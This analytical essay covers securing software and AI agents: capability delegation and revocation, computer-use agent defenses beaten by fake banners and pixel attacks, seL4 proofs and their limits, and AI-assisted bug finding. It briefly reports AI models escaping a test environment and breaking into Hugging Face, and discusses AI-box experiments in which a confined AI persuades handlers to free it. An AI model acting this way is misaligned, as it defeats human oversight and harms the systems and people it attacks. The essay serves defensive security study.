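If an agent passes a capability on to other agents, the owner can still cut them off, as long as the capability runs through a forwarder with a switch. Revocation can't take back a document that an agent has already read, and the owner also has to decide how much access to revoke. Karp (2026), in *Delegation technologies*, asked a mailing list of capability programmers how AI agents might delegate authority. Miller answered that Kowal, for the Familiar, emphasized revoking everything that flowed from a grant, while he himself wanted to be able to cut off one branch and leave the rest. He expected Kowal's version soon and his own "much later," though Kowal thought both would come soon. Chris Hibbert, who has used several capability systems, added that restricting a capability was trivial in them but making it revocable took extra work.

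An agent may also misuse access it legitimately holds. Miller's Horton design helps people identify which agent was responsible. Suppose Alice's agent introduces Bob's agent to Carol's. Bob's agent gets its own connection to Carol's, so Carol can tell its requests from those of Alice's agent. She also knows who made the introduction, and can cut off Bob's agent without cutting off Alice's. This works well when people deal with each other repeatedly and have a reputation to lose, but much less well against an agent that needs to succeed only once.

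Prevention is hard here too, because the misuse can look like normal work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. An attacker who cannot change such an agent's plan can still change what it sees. The defenses had trouble telling fake cookie banners from real ones, and an attack that altered pixels got past even the strongest check. Rules about the order of actions can catch some other mistakes. CaMeLoT can reject a plan before it runs if any path through it disconnects a computer from the network without the required approval.

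Broad tasks are a harder problem for Miller, because even the least authority needed to "run my business" is a great deal of authority. It may also be impossible to know in advance what such a task will need. Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues saw on ordinary tasks came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. In *AgentDyn* (2026), whose tasks change as the agent works, GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with each defense built around it than it did undefended.

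The natural reply is to grant authority a piece at a time, as the Familiar does with its directory. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, still lists this as an open research problem, partly because people want agents for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day. It also describes a cruder rule that needs no foresight, under which an agent may have any two of private data, untrusted content and outside communication, but not all three. That would stop an agent from leaking your mail to a stranger, but it would also rule out an ordinary email assistant, which needs all three.

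Granting authority piece by piece means asking people for permission more often, and the Forum warns that some will approve requests without reading them. CapDesk's file dialog avoids the extra question because you have to choose a file anyway. But a convincing message can persuade you to choose the wrong file, and Miller and his co-authors acknowledge that phishing works on capabilities as well as passwords. Least authority can still limit the loss if organizations apply it to their staff, because a grid operator who can control only one substation can't be tricked into handing over the others.

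## Whether defense can keep up: proven software and the problem of adoption

Least authority is only as strong as the kernel or language that enforces it. Peterson and colleagues claim that to the extent that a system is formally secure, its security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence. Even a very intelligent attacker cannot find an exception to a true theorem. If they are right, people could finish this part of the defense against AGI before anyone builds it.

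### What seL4's developers proved

Their main example is the seL4 kernel, which gives programs access to memory and devices only through capabilities. Its developers wrote a formal specification of how the kernel should respond to every request. They proved, with a computer checking every step, that the C code never does anything the specification rules out, and that a program can't change data (integrity) or read it (confidentiality) without authority.

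The seL4 team finished the first proof in July 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The work took roughly 20 person-years, nearly half of it spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. At that rate, the Linux kernel, with about 40 million lines, would take around 90,000 person-years. Much of the work also has to be repeated for each type of processor. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proof effort, did not complete the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips until August 2026.

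Peterson and colleagues also point to seL4's record against a "red team" of hackers hired to break in. In the best-known test, in 2015, DARPA gave the hackers six weeks to attack Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a robotic helicopter. They started with control of the Linux system that ran the camera. They could crash that system but could not get from it to the flight controls. This is good evidence that seL4 can confine a hostile program, but weaker evidence that the kernel has no flaws, because the hackers had only six weeks and attacked only one design.

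### Where the proof ends

Heiser (2026), who has long led seL4 research, calls the kernel "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)." Some of those assumptions have turned out to be wrong. The seL4 (2026) release notes for version 16, from July, describe three security flaws:

- On some 32-bit Arm systems, a program could crash the whole machine by requesting a cache operation on memory that was no longer in use. This affected verified versions of seL4, because the proof assumes that cache operations work.
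- On some Arm systems, one program could overwrite a register value belonging to another. This also affected verified versions, because the proof assumes that the kernel saves and restores registers correctly.
- On some x86 systems, a malicious virtual machine and its manager could together run their own code inside the kernel. No proof covers that configuration.

The notes for seL4 version 14 describe another crash, again only in an unverified x86 configuration (seL4, 2025). Anthropic later reported several more issues. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the audit that followed strengthened the parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover.

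None of these flaws contradicts the theorem, so the claim about intelligence still holds in a narrow form. But intelligence helps an attacker notice where a real machine departs from the proof's assumptions. People had missed the Arm crash in every earlier version. Least authority limited the harm, because two common toolkits for building on seL4 don't give components the capabilities needed to trigger the crash.

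The confidentiality proof also largely leaves out timing. Two programs that share a processor usually share its cache, so one can slow the other down by an amount that depends on a secret. The slowed program can then learn something about the secret by timing its own work, without reading forbidden memory.

A proof also can't show that the designers specified the right behavior. If an engineer gives the camera software a capability to the flight controls, seL4 will correctly enforce that permission and let the camera software fly the helicopter.

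Peterson and colleagues consider the hardware supply chain the hardest problem after insecure operating systems. A factory could build in a trapdoor, a hidden circuit that gives control to anyone who knows the trigger, and proofs about software would not protect against it. They think it likely that the National Security Agency has already used national security letters to force Intel and AMD to build in trapdoors. That argument is poor, since such letters normally come from the FBI and demand records, not changes to a product. The danger is still real, because another government or a bribed engineer could have a trapdoor added.

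Their remedy starts with an open processor design with its own security proof. The owner would load it onto a chip with reconfigurable circuits, using a random layout each time, so that a saboteur at the factory could not know which part to corrupt. They estimate that this would reduce performance by at least a factor of ten and call it "hopelessly unadoptable."

### Persuasion and cryptography

Nick Bostrom objected that a superintelligence on secure, isolated hardware might persuade its handlers to release it, even if it could communicate only by text. No kernel can prevent such persuasion. Peterson and colleagues can't rule out this possibility, but they doubt people are so gullible and suggest experiments to find out.

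In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky ran two informal experiments in which he played a confined AI and tried to persuade someone, by text, to let him out. Both opponents let him out, though they had been confident that they would not. He kept the transcripts private and lost some later rounds, so nobody knows how often this would work, but the results suggest that a human persuader can sometimes succeed.

For now, an AI has easier ways out than persuading people. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped their test environment without persuading anyone, and many people willingly give AI agents access to their email and files.

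Cryptography is a weaker foundation than a verified kernel. In a 2022 chapter, Miller and his co-authors wrote that modern algorithms provide separation that "seems close enough to perfect." In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed cryptographic weaknesses they had found and reported to the US government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that they had restricted access to the findings, so outsiders can't judge how much of the chapter's view still holds.

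The claim about intelligence never applied to most cryptography, which relies on the belief that nobody can solve certain mathematical problems quickly, because a smarter attacker might solve one. seL4's boundaries within a single machine don't depend on such problems, although the signatures on its software updates may. Capabilities used between machines do depend on them, so a serious break in cryptography would damage Miller's plan for cooperation across networks much more than his plan for confining programs.

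### Proofs written by AI

AI may already have made it easier to prove software secure. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes. According to the Russian news site OpenNET (2026), the researchers turned each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error, and Claude then proved it. The proofs total about 180 million lines, roughly 900 times the length of the original seL4 proof. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

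Most of these proofs establish much less than seL4's. An image library could pass even if it decoded every image incorrectly. These proofs also cover code compiled for RISC-V processors, while most servers use x86. The security firm Zellic has started work on x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete x86 Linux program. Experts produced the proof with the help of frontier models.

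Even so, this approach avoids part of the adoption problem, because a proof about an existing library doesn't slow it down or require anyone to rewrite it.

Proved code can still depend on software that has bugs. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzzed a verified version of the compression library zlib. According to the results that jmason.ie (2026) quotes, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the application code. Both bugs found were outside what the proofs covered, and one was a buffer overflow in the runtime, the support code that programs written in the Lean language depend on.

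Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Udinmwen (2026), in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, reports that Claude wrote out a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, so the length of a proof is no longer a barrier. But the theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Nobody has a similarly short, agreed statement of what it means for software to run the power grid safely.

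### Why secure designs spread slowly

Peterson and colleagues think the main obstacle is adoption, since most of the techniques have been known for decades. A new company has little reason to spend money on unusual security, because attackers prefer bigger targets and it only has to be no easier to attack than its neighbors. Hiring people who know the standard methods is also cheaper than training people in other ones. By the time the company is worth attacking, its software is hard to replace, but it can afford a security team to manage the danger.

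Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe the same behavior in "trailing-edge" organizations, which run old software with few security staff. They expect AI to expose these organizations to attackers who used to ignore them. Peterson and colleagues predicted that such pressure would finally make secure design worthwhile, but might destroy much of the world's software first. They doubt that a disaster would be enough to change minds, because frightened managers tend to buy more of whatever the industry already considers best practice.

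They also say that a security mechanism is unlikely to spread widely if it costs even 3% more than the insecure alternative. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule. In 2018 the makers of the main operating systems slowed some programs by much more than 3% to protect against Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors. The danger was specific, and the fix came in an ordinary update that required almost no one to rewrite software. Compatibility may therefore matter more than speed, which would make it harder to win adoption for a design that changes how programs get permission to act.

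### Growing the new system inside the old

Since nobody will replace the world's software at once, Miller and his co-authors propose a "genetic takeover," a term from biology for growing a new system inside an old one until the new one can replace it. Personal computers eventually displaced mainframes from most uses this way. They started with jobs that mainframes did badly, so they didn't have to compete for the same work while their software and user base grew.

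Their other analogy is earthquake safety. Cities require owners to reinforce unsafe buildings during other renovations rather than demolish every one, and the whole building stock slowly becomes safer.

People bought personal computers because they could do new things with them, whereas owners reinforce buildings because the law requires it. Better security is more like reinforcement, since its benefit is mostly invisible until something goes wrong. For people to adopt it voluntarily, it probably needs some other attraction, such as letting strangers' plugins run safely inside an application. Otherwise it needs regulation, about which Miller and his co-authors say little.

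### Blockchains as a hostile nursery

Miller and his co-authors hope that the blockchains that survive attacks will be strong enough to support other software. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain together, so no single owner can quietly change it. If thieves exploit a flaw in one, the victims usually have nobody to compensate them, so weak systems fail early and publicly.

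The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain, showed the limit of this in 2016. The program sent an investor's money out before reducing the investor's recorded balance. An attacker wrote a program that requested the money again as soon as each payment arrived, until it had taken about $60 million. Ethereum itself worked as designed. Most of its community then adopted a new version of the history in which the theft had not happened, which Peterson and colleagues call a terrible precedent.

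Least authority alone would not have stopped the theft, because the attacker was entitled to make withdrawals. Miller had described this general hazard in his thesis ten years earlier. It arises when a program calls outside code before it has finished updating its own records. E avoids many such cases by letting a program send a message and finish its current step before the recipient acts.

Insecure computers around a blockchain can also undermine it. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. They altered the JavaScript of the wallet service Bybit used, so Bybit's staff approved a transaction they had not intended.

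The larger problem is that this kind of selection requires failures. Investors can lose $60 million and others can learn from it, but a country cannot improve its power grid by letting weak versions collapse. At best, grid operators can adopt components that have already been tested on blockchains.

### Where capability systems are in use

In 2017 Peterson and colleagues listed several promising capability projects and said that none had achieved widespread industry adoption. That is still true of general-purpose computing, but some have found niches:

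- seL4 runs in security- and safety-critical systems, and the Chinese carmaker NIO uses it in electric cars. Two companies that recently joined the seL4 Foundation want to take such designs further. Neutrality is building a cloud service on seL4, and Gapfruit works on industrial controls and energy infrastructure.
- Capsicum has been part of the FreeBSD operating system since 2012, and several of its standard tools use it. Linux has not adopted it.
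- CHERI is at an earlier stage than the 2022 chapter implied when it said that recent Arm chips included it. Those chips were Morello prototypes, which Arm made for research. Other companies have since announced commercial designs, mostly for small embedded devices.
- Hardened JavaScript has probably reached the most people. Endo lists Agoric and MetaMask, a popular cryptocurrency wallet, among the projects that rely on it.

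This pattern fits the economic argument, since most of these users would suffer directly from a break-in. But proven software has not yet replaced much other software.

### Repairing the old software instead

The rival strategy is to keep existing software and use AI to remove its flaws before attackers find them. The theoretical case for this is reasonable. Murphy and Stone cite work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who argue that when both sides spend more, attackers benefit at first because defenders have missed so many flaws. At high levels of spending, defenders benefit, because a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws and a thorough enough search could find them all. But real programs change, and each change can add flaws.

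Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, is the largest test so far. Hill, in *Claude found 10,000 critical bugs in a month*, reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Anthropic also ran the model on 281 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the results as of May 22, 2026:

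| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates the model found | 23,019 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 |
| Fixed in the projects' code | 97 |

The last figure is an early count, and many more fixes have probably followed. But about nine in ten of the model's findings were correct, so the delay came mainly from a shortage of people to check and fix them. Later results from Microsoft look better. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI-assisted search in which 59 reports led to 38 accepted fixes. The researchers also showed that eight attacks could give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

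A fix helps only once people install it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in the code that underpins most server firmware and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. Murphy and Stone cite a British government finding that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax received a warning about a critical flaw and patched most of its systems, but missed one, which attackers used to steal the records of about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told the company years earlier to automate its patching.

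Faster repair can increase the danger for organizations that are slow to install fixes, because each published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. AI shortens the time attackers need to turn that information into a working attack. Confinement has an advantage here because it limits the damage from both undiscovered and unpatched flaws.

But an organization that can't install a free update promptly is even less likely to redesign its software. It will probably get better protection only if its suppliers build that protection into their products, or if it moves its work to a company that manages security for it.

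Industrial systems are harder to protect by either route. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that models work best on widely used software like the code they were trained on, and are likely to find fewer flaws in industrial controls and old embedded devices. An attacker who knows those systems well could compensate for the models' weakness. The grid, where Miller and his co-authors want to start, depends on such equipment, so AI-assisted repair may reach it late.

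For most software, repair is the better immediate investment because it improves the programs people already use. But repaired programs still have more authority than they need. Rebuilding makes most sense where that excess authority is most dangerous and a few suppliers can change the design for everyone, as in industrial control software and the systems that run AI agents.
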